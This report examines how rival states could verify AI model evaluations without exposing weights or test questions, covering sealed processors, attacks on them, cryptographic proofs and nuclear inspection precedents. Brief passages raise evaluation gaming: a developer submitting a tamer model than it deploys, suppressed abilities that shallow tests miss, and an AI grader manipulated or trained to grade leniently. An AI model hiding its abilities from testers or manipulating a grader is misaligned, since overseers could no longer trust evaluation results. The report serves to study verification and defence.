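| Party | What it inspects first | What it learns | What should stay hidden from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning side | Test code, shared software, attestation | That the test ran, and the score if both agree | Questions and answers |
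| Relying side | Code that runs the model, shared software, attestation | The score, the hash of the weights and perhaps parts of the model's design | Weights |
| Operator of the machine | Nothing | How much data went in and how long the test took | Weights, questions and answers |

The score itself reveals very little about the model. A score out of 500 has 501 possible values, which is about 9 bits, while a one-terabyte model has 8 trillion bits. Repeated tests would reveal more, so the two sides should agree on a maximum number of runs. Whoever started the machine can switch it off, but gains little from doing so before the score is released.

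### From stand-ins to real secrets

The first trial between two organisations used no secret material. The non-profit OpenMined, which writes software for working with private data, ran it in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing time. The tester could see the model's full design. The organisers warned that in a larger system, the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model.

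In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system that also publishes the signed result in a public log. They put Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. The enclave could use only ordinary processors, not the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models. The model produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12.

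Little of that slowdown came from the sealing, since the same number of processor cores without an enclave produced only 2.04 tokens per second. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it in memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on the knowledge questions, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU, and a government would not want to judge a rival's best model by a version that performs worse.

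Newer GPUs also have enclaves. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that outside testers examined Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on an Nvidia H100. AVERI, the American non-profit that proposed the assurance levels, used prompts that no model had processed before, from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. These prompts covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to look for content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

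Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Google did not rewrite all of its proprietary code for running the model, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. Outsiders could read the operating system's source code but could not rebuild the system exactly. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. The method's security also depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding, and in this case the cloud provider owned the model. These safeguards are probably good enough to keep test questions out of Google's training data, but a Chinese ministry could not accept them for questions about nuclear weapons.

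The slowdown from sealed hardware now looks manageable. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found larger delays on a single GPU, about 21% for one small model and 27–30% for another. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial on eight GPUs with a much larger model, GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells sealed computing, so they have an interest in a good result. Ordinary use was about 7% slower, and use with tools that copy out the model's internal states was about 33% slower, so a ten-day test with those tools would take a little over thirteen days.

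Model size is also less of an obstacle than it was. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart noted that Nvidia's protection worked only on a single H100, which is too small for a leading model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation that also encrypts the links between GPUs, so one enclave can cover several of them. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing does, and American and Chinese lawyers would presumably need longer than Google's and AVERI's. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

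### Is the tested model the one in use?

An enclave can prove which file it tested, but the owning side might have prepared a tamer model just for the test. Scher and Thiergart suggest an agreement requiring deployed models to run in enclaves too, so that an inspector could compare the hash of the weights in use with the hash from the test. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, every reply comes with a signed statement that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result, and the enclave loads a model only if its hash matches.

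Changing one bit of a terabyte file gives a completely different hash, so a model fails exact matching after any change. Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, and often change them between an outside test and release. Schnabl and colleagues handle compression by doing it inside an enclave, which signs a statement that the compressed file came from the original.

A signed version history would do the same for every change. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working system that trains a model and then issues a signed list of the data, settings and resulting files. Anyone with one of the files can check its hash against the list. Scher and Thiergart hope that such records could show that the model in use differs from the tested one by only a few changes. But even a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards, so the two sides would have to agree on which changes require a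 new test.

A signed history also cannot prove that its first entry was true. Inspectors can check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source and comparing hashes. But *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that training the same model twice produces different weights, because small differences in the order of calculations add up over millions of steps. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running parts of the training and comparing the hashes, but this would work only if the developer had made the training exactly repeatable.

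The weights are also only part of the system people use. A model with the same weights may refuse a request under one set of instructions and answer it under another, or gain new abilities when someone connects it to a web browser. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) warns that a model's name does not specify which configuration a safety claim is about. An attestation would therefore have to cover the instructions, filters and tools as well.

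If the owning side won't deploy its models in enclaves, the relying side can compare behaviour instead. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes a method for coding agents in which the checker gives a known copy of the model a set of tasks, records how it behaves, and later gives the same tasks to the service that claims to use it. A match is evidence, but not proof, that the weights are the same. Anyone can run this check on a public service, but not on a model that an army or company uses only in private.

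For private models, Scher and Thiergart fall back on spying. If a country were using a much stronger model than the one it had submitted, the effects might be visible in its economy or armed forces. They concede that its use in AI research or cyber operations, both of which would worry a rival, would be hard to detect.

### Whom both sides still have to trust

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that making evaluations technically secure was "nearly solved in theory" for basic tests, but that existing hardware might not be secure enough for use between states. They estimated that it would take one to four years to be able to prove that the same model was trained, tested and deployed. Trials since then support their judgement about basic tests.

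The doubts about sealed hardware concern the people who make and guard it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the enclaves of the American chip maker AMD, says users must trust that AMD has not built a secret way into the chip, that the chip's internal software has no exploitable flaws, and that the encryption methods hold. Adding an Nvidia GPU means trusting a second company as well, because, as *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) points out, Nvidia's protection depends on a trustworthy Intel or AMD processor beside it.

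AMD and Nvidia design their chips, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the most advanced ones. Someone at its factory could also, in principle, alter a design, and neither the United States nor China could easily find the change in a finished chip with billions of parts. TSMC's location makes the chips harder for both countries to trust, since China claims Taiwan and the United States arms it.

Whoever holds the signing keys may have more power than anyone else involved. The chip maker's certificate is the only reason to believe that a signature came from a real enclave. Anyone who obtained the key behind those certificates could certify an enclave that did not exist, without going near the test site. The side that owns the model would then find the attestation valid and send its weights to the thief.

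Finally, somebody has to guard the running machine. The AMD guide says users must trust whoever houses it not to attack the chip physically, and researchers have shown over the past two years that such attacks cost little.

### Attacks on sealed processors

Earlier research had put the equipment cost of one kind of physical attack at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) carried out such an attack for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts. They published it in October 2025, and others followed.

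| Attack | What the researchers achieved | Access they needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Took signing keys from fully updated Intel machines and faked attestations | Physical access, and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |
| Attack on first-generation AMD enclaves, May 2026 | Extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys | Software only | Not given |
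| DDRop, September 2026 | Read protected memory and faked attestations on Intel machines | One short visit, and control of the server's software | $159 in parts |
| Mior, November 2026 | Read and changed protected memory and faked attestations on an AMD machine | Control of the server's software, including its start-up software, and an add-on device such as a graphics card | Not given |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | Read protected data, including a disk-encryption key, on AMD machines | Control of the server's software | Not given |

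TEE.fail also defeated the protection on Nvidia's GPUs without attacking the GPUs themselves. Chuang and colleagues used stolen Intel keys to run AI work on an unprotected machine that still passed Nvidia's attestation check.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the software-only attack on older AMD processors. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts on one recent AMD chip. AMD had listed fixes for both November attacks, but server makers were still waiting for part of them. These attacks were laboratory demonstrations, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that criminals or spies had used TEE.fail.

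AMD said it had no plans to defend against TEE.fail, and both AMD and Intel said they had never promised protection against physical attacks. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, argues that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to guard against. *PAL*M* (2026), a newer scheme for attesting facts about AI models, also leaves physical attacks out of scope.

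A company that rents cloud servers may trust its provider not to tamper with them, since the provider would lose customers if it were caught. Rival states have more reason to worry. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) names three ways an attacker might get to a machine: through an on-site technician, by tampering with it on its way to the site, or through a government that compels access. A host state's intelligence service could use any of the three.

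Checking the hardware remotely adds another weakness, which SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes in its report on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attestation shows which software is running but not where the machine is, so an attacker can let a user check a genuine enclave and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

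The two powers could reduce much of this risk by preparing the server together and watching it day and night. Every attack in the table whose access the researchers describe in detail requires control of the server's software, and two also require someone to visit the machine, so an attacker would have to get past the guards as well as the chip's defenses. Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting only individual processors that are known to be in a secure place. The two sides could record the identity of the chip in the guarded room and send secrets only to that chip.

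But this makes the arrangement depend again on the building, the guards and the host state, which the hardware was supposed to make less important. The enclave would still be worth having, though it would be unwise to rely on it alone, because it would keep the weights and questions from the laboratory's own staff and so lower the leak probability in the exposure formula.

### An American chip is not neutral

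Guards cannot protect against a backdoor built in by the chip's designer. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. If the model and the cloud provider are American too, China has to trust that several American companies would refuse to help their own government read Chinese test questions or change a score. There is no public evidence that any of them has built such a backdoor. Still, Chinese officials have questioned Nvidia about backdoors, and a government deciding whether to reveal what it knows about weapons can refuse on suspicion alone.

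China could offer its own hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that Huawei has also built or announced sealed computing for AI chips. But Washington would have the same objection to Chinese hardware. The US Commerce Department also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the score more reliable but the secrets less safe. Suppose an American chip and a Chinese chip each have a 10% chance of being compromised, independently. A false score could appear on both only if both were compromised, and the chance of that is 1%. But one compromised chip is enough to leak the weights and the questions, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 19%.

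*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests moving the authority to approve software from a chip maker that one side distrusts to a verifier that the parties choose. That side would no longer have to trust the chip maker with the keys, but it would still have to trust the chip's designer and the factory. The verifier would also be one more intermediary whose neutrality the two governments would have to agree on.

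The owner of a closed model will probably insist on chips from its own country. In a test of an American model, the American company would then have little to fear from the chip, and China would bear most of the risk. China could limit that risk by sending only questions it could accept the Americans seeing. If the model is sold publicly, China could also mix in harmless questions and check whether the results match those from the public version. China would be better off than if it ran the test in the American company's own laboratory, but it would still be trusting its rival's equipment.

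### What a score leaves out

Even if a perfect enclave released a true score, the relying side would learn little about how safe the model is. Suppose a model gives dangerous help on none of 500 questions. By a standard statistical rule, the relying side can be 95% confident that the true rate on questions of that kind is below about 3/500, or 0.6%. A million such questions could still produce up to 6,000 dangerous answers. The score also doesn't measure how the model responds to kinds of questions that the testers did not think of.

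A low score may also understate what the model can do. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* lists what shallow tests do not reliably detect, including suppressed abilities, hidden mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that the developer has only partly removed. A human tester can follow up on a strange answer, but an agreed program can do only what both sides approved in advance.

The Gemini enclave released the model's answers, which AVERI's staff decrypted and graded themselves. That would be awkward between rivals, because a good answer to a question about nerve agents is itself dangerous, and an American company could hardly send one to Beijing. The grading would have to happen inside the enclave, so that only a score came out. An AI judge would probably do it, which would create the same problem of unreliable grading that Singapore's joint tests had.

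*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes giving testers a standard set of tools for studying a model's internal signals inside an enclave, with limits on what may leave it. The trial on GLM-5.1 suggests that such tools can run at a tolerable speed. But both sides must approve the code for every new experiment, and each experiment releases more information than a score would. A thousand experiments returning one megabyte each would release a gigabyte. That is far too little to rebuild a one-terabyte model, but it could reveal a good deal about how the model works.

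*Auditor in a box* proposes keeping both the flexibility and the secrecy by putting an AI model in the enclave in place of the human intermediary. The model could follow up on odd answers, grade them and release only a verdict. Scher and Thiergart similarly imagine an "evaluations bot" that the two countries build together. The countries would have to agree on a model that was skilled enough to do the job and that the model under test could not manipulate. An open model that both could study is the obvious choice, but there is no reliable way to tell from a model's weights whether somebody has trained it to grade one country's models leniently.

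## Cryptographic proofs and jointly built inspection equipment

A sealed processor requires both powers to trust whoever made the chip. Some cryptographic methods work on any computer, so a Chinese official could check a claim about an American model on a Chinese machine. Arms control engineers have taken a different approach, using instruments that both sides design and inspect.

### Computing on secrets that nobody reveals

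Multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from their secrets without showing those secrets to each other. Suppose the owning side's model is a single secret weight, 7, and the relying side's question is a single secret number, 5. The model answers by multiplying the two. Both sides keep only the last two digits of every sum, so 107 counts as 7.

Suppose the owning side's secret is 7, the relying side's secret is 5, and every sum keeps only its last two digits. Each side splits its secret into two random-looking shares, keeps one and sends the other. The owning side keeps 62 and sends 45, which add up to 107, or 7. The relying side keeps 24 and sends 81, which add up to 105, or 5. A single share reveals nothing about the secret. To add the secrets, each side adds the two shares it now holds. The owning side gets 62 + 81 = 143, or 43, and the relying side gets 45 + 24 =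 69. These two results add up to 112, or 12, which is 7 + 5.

To multiply, they need help from a dealer, who picks two random numbers, say 20 and 9, and multiplies them to get 180. The dealer gives each side one share of all three numbers. The two sides then use their shares to work out how far each secret is from the dealer's number: 7 − 20 = −13 and 5 − 9 = −4. Both may see these differences, which are useless to anyone who doesn't know the 20 and the 9. The rest is school algebra:

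7 × 5 = (20 − 13) × (9 − 4) = 180 − (13 × 9) − (4 × 20) + (13 × 4) = 35

Each party can calculate its own share of the right-hand side, and the two shares add up to 35. Running a language model mostly takes billions of additions and multiplications, though a few steps need more elaborate methods.

A neutral host could act as the dealer without seeing the weights or the questions. But if the dealer revealed the 9 to the owning side, that side could work out the question, since 9 − 4 = 5. The two rivals can also generate the random numbers together, which takes more computing.

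These methods still require a lot of computation and data exchange. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes a two-server system that runs 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as the best earlier one of its kind and exchanges 9–16% less data. But these results are for BERT and GPT-style models, which are far smaller than today's leading models. The servers also need a new set of keys every time they run the model, so a test of 500 questions would use at least 500 sets. FuseFSS assumes that both servers follow the rules, which rivals would not assume about each other, and it normally treats the model as public.

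Distance slows the calculation further, because the two computers have to exchange messages throughout. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the overhead to this communication. A message takes roughly a fifth of a second to travel from Washington to Beijing and back. If a model needed 500 exchanges for each token, it would spend 100 seconds per token waiting. In a single building the wait would be well under a second, so a neutral host could help simply by providing two guarded rooms with a cable between them.

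Homomorphic encryption avoids the constant exchange. The relying side sends encrypted questions, the owning side runs its model on them without decrypting them, and only the relying side can read the answers. The company Belfort runs an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way. According to Belfort's *Current limitations*, each conversation is limited to one prompt of at most 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together can have at most 513. That is enough for a short quiz, but the relying side cannot tell from encryption alone which model produced the answers.

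### Proving a score without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced an answer. The owning side first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. Suppose the model has two weights, 3 and 5, and scores a question by multiplying them by the question's two numbers and adding the results. For the question (2, 4), the score is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The owning side can prove this as follows:

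1. It picks two random masks, say 10 and 7, commits to them, and announces what they would score on the same question: 10 × 2 + 7 × 4 = 48.
2. The relying side picks a random number, say 6.
3. The owning side multiplies each weight by 6, adds the mask, and sends the results: 6 × 3 + 10 = 28 and 6 × 5 + 7 = 37.
4. The relying side scores these two numbers, 28 × 2 + 37 × 4 = 204, and compares the result with 6 × 26 + 48, which is also 204.

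The relying side never learns the masks, so it cannot recover 3 and 5 from 28 and 37. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders, as in the example with shares, so that the masks hide the weights completely. With a suitable commitment, the relying side can also check that 28 and 37 came from the committed numbers. To claim a score of 27, the owning side would have had to announce 42 instead of 48 in the first step, so it would have had to guess beforehand that the relying side would choose 6. When the relying side chooses from billions of numbers, a false score almost never passes the check.

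Until recently, proofs for whole language models were far too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. It also cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days, after 23 days of preparation. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, whereas newer systems prove a long stretch of text at once.

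In November 2026, Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, which they tested on the open 400-billion-parameter model Llama 4 Maverick. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify. Using FlashProve takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU compute as running the model normally.

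FlashProve is fast enough for a simple test. By default, each proof covers only the model's most likely next token, according to Solberg (2026) in *Sable*. One token is enough to answer a multiple-choice question. Proving the answers to 500 such questions, each 1,024 tokens long, would take about 78 minutes on one GPU, and checking the proofs would take under two and a half hours. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

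The model in the proof differs slightly from the one people use, though. Ordinary AI calculations involve rounding that varies slightly from run to run, so proof systems substitute a version that works in whole numbers. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version and the 16-bit model disagreed on the most likely token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Sable, a rival system that Solberg built, came within 1.7 percentage points of the ordinary models on two standard benchmarks. A government could accept an error of that size unless the score were very close to an agreed limit.

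Long tasks are a bigger problem. Sable can prove a sequence of 16,384 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 398 seconds, but an AI agent may use hundreds of thousands of tokens on one job, and part of the proving work grows with the square of the sequence length. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that they would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. Proofs of this kind also don't show that the web pages and tools an agent used were genuine.

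Some testers also want to train the model a little further to see what it can do with its safeguards removed. They would need a proof of that training as well. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) produces one in 130.6 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, but only for a 512-token sample. Leading models are far larger, and further training usually takes much more text.

Proving only random samples of the computation takes less computing than proving all of it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that does this while the company runs its model as usual. At the default setting, a company could skip just under half of the computing and still pass. That setting might catch a business that secretly sells a smaller model, but a rival government would want a much stricter one, which takes more computing.

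| Method | Are the weights hidden from the relying side? | Are the questions hidden from the owning side? | Does it show which model ran? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two-party computation (FuseFSS) | Possible, but the model is public by default | Yes | Only if both sides follow the rules |
| Homomorphic encryption (Belfort) | Yes | Yes | No |

With FlashProve, the owning side sees the questions because it has to run the model on them to make the proof. If it commits to its weights first, it cannot train that model on the questions, but it can use them to prepare its next model. The relying side would therefore need new questions every time and could never send any that revealed what it knows about weapons. Cryptographers can combine the methods in the table to hide both sides' secrets and prove which model ran, but the combined overhead would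 make this impractical for a leading model for now.

### Three nuclear precedents

Nuclear inspectors answer simpler questions, such as whether a sealed container holds plutonium from a weapon. They could find out by measuring the container's radiation, but the measurements would also reveal details of the weapon's design.

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the agency could inspect plutonium from dismantled weapons. They designed instruments that measured the radiation inside a shielded cabinet and compared it with limits they had agreed on, to determine whether there was plutonium, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than a set mass. The inspectors would see only a green or red light for each question. Engineers call this an information barrier. A sensor cut the power if anyone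 opened the cabinet.

The initiative ended in 2002 with most of the technical work done and a draft agreement ready, but neither country ever submitted plutonium under it. Russian engineers at the Sarov weapons laboratory later built a working instrument of this kind and demonstrated it in 2009 to an audience that included Americans, but even then neither government started inspections.

Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify their dismantling. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, so British experts could not show Norwegians how a warhead works. In their first large exercise, in Norway in 2009, the two countries therefore swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear power dismantling an imaginary weapon, with radioactive cobalt standing in for the plutonium,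 and the British played the inspectors.

Britain and Norway also designed an information barrier together, using simple, inexpensive parts so that both could understand every component. Their work is good evidence that a country can help build and check equipment that protects a secret it doesn't know. It is weaker evidence that rivals could do the same, because the British and Norwegian engineers had no real reason to deceive each other.

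In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a test in which the instrument never records the secret. Inspectors would compare a warhead with one they already believed to be genuine, perhaps because they had picked it at random from a deployed missile. They would fire neutrons at each warhead, and a set of detectors would count the ones that passed through.

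Suppose a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to add 300 counts at one detector. The host country, which knows this, secretly preloads that detector with 700 counts so that it ends at 1,000. It preloads the other detectors so that they also end at about 1,000. The inspectors see roughly the same count everywhere and learn nothing about the design. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to add 450 counts at the first detector, that detector ends at 1,150.

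The host could try to cheat by preparing a special set of detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors decide at random which set goes with which warhead. A host with one honest set and one special set would escape detection half the time in one round, and about 3% of the time over five independent rounds. Glaser, Goldston and colleagues tested the method in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes, but no treaty has used it yet.

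### Who checks the equipment last?

The warhead's owner has to be sure that the information barrier has no hidden transmitter or memory that would carry the secret out, and the inspector has to be sure that it has no hidden switch that can force a green light. Each would like to examine the device alone just before the measurement, but anyone who does so could also tamper with it.

The inspector also cannot take the device home after the measurement, since it may contain traces of the secret. Engineers therefore build several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and another to dismantle in its own laboratory. The owner can let the inspector take the second copy because it has never been near a warhead.

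If the owner builds ten copies and rigs all of them, the inspector will find the trick in whichever one it dismantles. If the owner rigs five, there is a 28% chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and dismantles an unrigged one (5/10 × 5/9). If the inspector dismantles all nine copies it doesn't use, the owner's best plan is to rig just one and hope the inspector uses it. This works 10% of the time, and few governments would accept a 90% chance of being caught for one false result.

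Random selection works less well against a flaw in the shared design, because every copy has it. Dismantling a copy helps only if the inspector can recognise the flaw, which is realistic for a box of simple electronics but much less so for an AI chip.

### Guarantee processors and a shared computing site

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting a second, simpler processor beside each AI chip. This guarantee processor would monitor the chip, produce claims about its activity that others can check, and enforce agreed rules. A protective enclosure would disable the device if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

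The proposal differs from a commercial sealed processor mainly in who makes it. Aarne and Petrie would prefer an open design in which experts from all sides justify every choice, because subtle weaknesses are hard to spot afterwards. They mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

If the two blocs cannot work together that closely, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Both processors would sit in the same device, which would release an output only if the two agreed and would otherwise lock. This improves on running a test separately on an American and a Chinese chip, where one compromised chip is enough to leak the secrets. To send the weights out as an ordinary output, a thief would have to compromise both processors, because the device would not release a message that only one of them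 produced.

The two processors cannot stop a leak by radio or through changes in power use, so the enclosure has to. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, or letting each bloc build the enclosure for the other's chips. They admit that physical protection is a less established science than cryptography. A device that locks whenever its processors disagree also lets either side easily stop a test it expects to do badly in.

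Both sides would also want to watch the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest stationing a representative of each bloc there, sending chips to randomly chosen laboratories for testing, and closely examining about one in a thousand finished devices. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the close examination would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. But a thief may need only one compromised device to extract a model, and the examination would miss a single altered device 99.9% of the time.

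A single test site needs so few chips that the two sides could inspect them much more strictly. They might buy 100, choose 8 at random for use and dismantle 60. A saboteur who had altered one chip would have an 8% chance of getting it into the site and a 60% chance of being exposed. If the saboteur had altered five, the chance that none would be dismantled would be less than 1%. At about $30,000 each, the 60 dismantled chips would cost $1.8 million, a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

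The two powers could also concentrate on controlling what information leaves the test site, rather than on making the AI chips trustworthy. Ordinary AI servers would stand in a shielded room with no outside connection. The side that owns the model would bring its weights, and the side relying on the results would bring its questions, both on encrypted drives. Data could leave only through a small information barrier, like the British–Norwegian one, that the two sides had built together from parts simple enough to inspect. The barrier would pass on only an agreed verdict. Afterwards, both sides would watch a machine shred the servers and drives.

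In that room, a backdoor in an American or Chinese chip would have no connection through which to send what it collected, but it could still falsify the score. To guard against this, each side could supply one set of servers, and the barrier would report a result only if the two sets agreed. The two sides would have to fix the order of every calculation in advance, or use a whole-number version of the model, because different chips round differently. The owning side would also have to put its weights on its rival's servers, so it would depend entirely on the walls, the barrier and the shredder to keep them secret.

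This kind of site needs less new technology than guarantee processors do. Scher and Thiergart say most of the technical methods they surveyed need years of research, but physical access can often replace them. Inspectors can walk around a room, count the cables and watch the door. Countries have done this at nuclear sites for decades.

### What is left for the host to do

The host of such a site would never need the keys to the weights or the questions. It would mainly guard the equipment between the random selection and the test, and from the test until the shredding. A spy who recruited one of the guards would not get the secrets directly, but might have a few minutes alone with the barrier. Seals from both sides would make any tampering harder to hide.

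The rivals can choose a device at random without trusting the host. Each side writes a number from 0 to 99 and seals it in an envelope, and the last two digits of the sum decide which device they use. If one side writes 83 and the other 45, the sum is 128 and they use device 28. Neither side can steer the result without knowing the other's number. The host can hold both envelopes and open them together, so that neither side can withdraw its number after seeing the other's.

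If a seal is broken or a server fails halfway through a test, each side will suspect the other, and an outside witness who was in the room can say what happened. A small country with no AI expertise could fill this role well, which makes choosing a host much easier than if the host had to run the test.

### What repeated answers give away

Even with perfect equipment, a series of answers can reveal much more than any single answer. Suppose an inspector knows that a warhead contains between 1 and 9 kilograms of plutonium and may ask whether the mass is above any limit the inspector chooses. Each question about the midpoint halves the remaining range, so after eight answers the inspector knows the mass to within about 31 grams. This is one reason to agree on a single limit before measurements begin.

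A relying side could use the same trick on an AI model. If it runs a 500-question test and then repeats it without one question, the difference between the two scores shows whether the model got that question right. Doing this for every question would show in detail what its rival's model can and cannot do.

The owning side can similarly learn about the secret questions without seeing them. It could submit a second version of its model after removing everything the model knew about one nerve agent. If the score fell by three, it would know that about three of the questions concerned that agent. By repeating this for other subjects, it could find out which weapons the relying side worries about most.

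Adding random error to each score slows both sides down but does not stop them. If the barrier added a typical error of 10 points, averaging 100 repeats with fresh errors would reduce the error to about 1 point. Zero-knowledge proofs can also leak information when they fail. Song points out that when the real model and its whole-number version disagree, an honest company may be unable to produce a proof. Whether a proof appears then depends on hidden details of the model, and somebody who sends enough queries can learn about those details from which queries fail.

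Any limit on the number of runs should therefore cover every version of the model and of the test, and the runs must be counted. The barrier is a poor place to keep the count, because the owning side wants the barrier's memory wiped after every test. A paper ledger signed by both rivals and the host would be enough.
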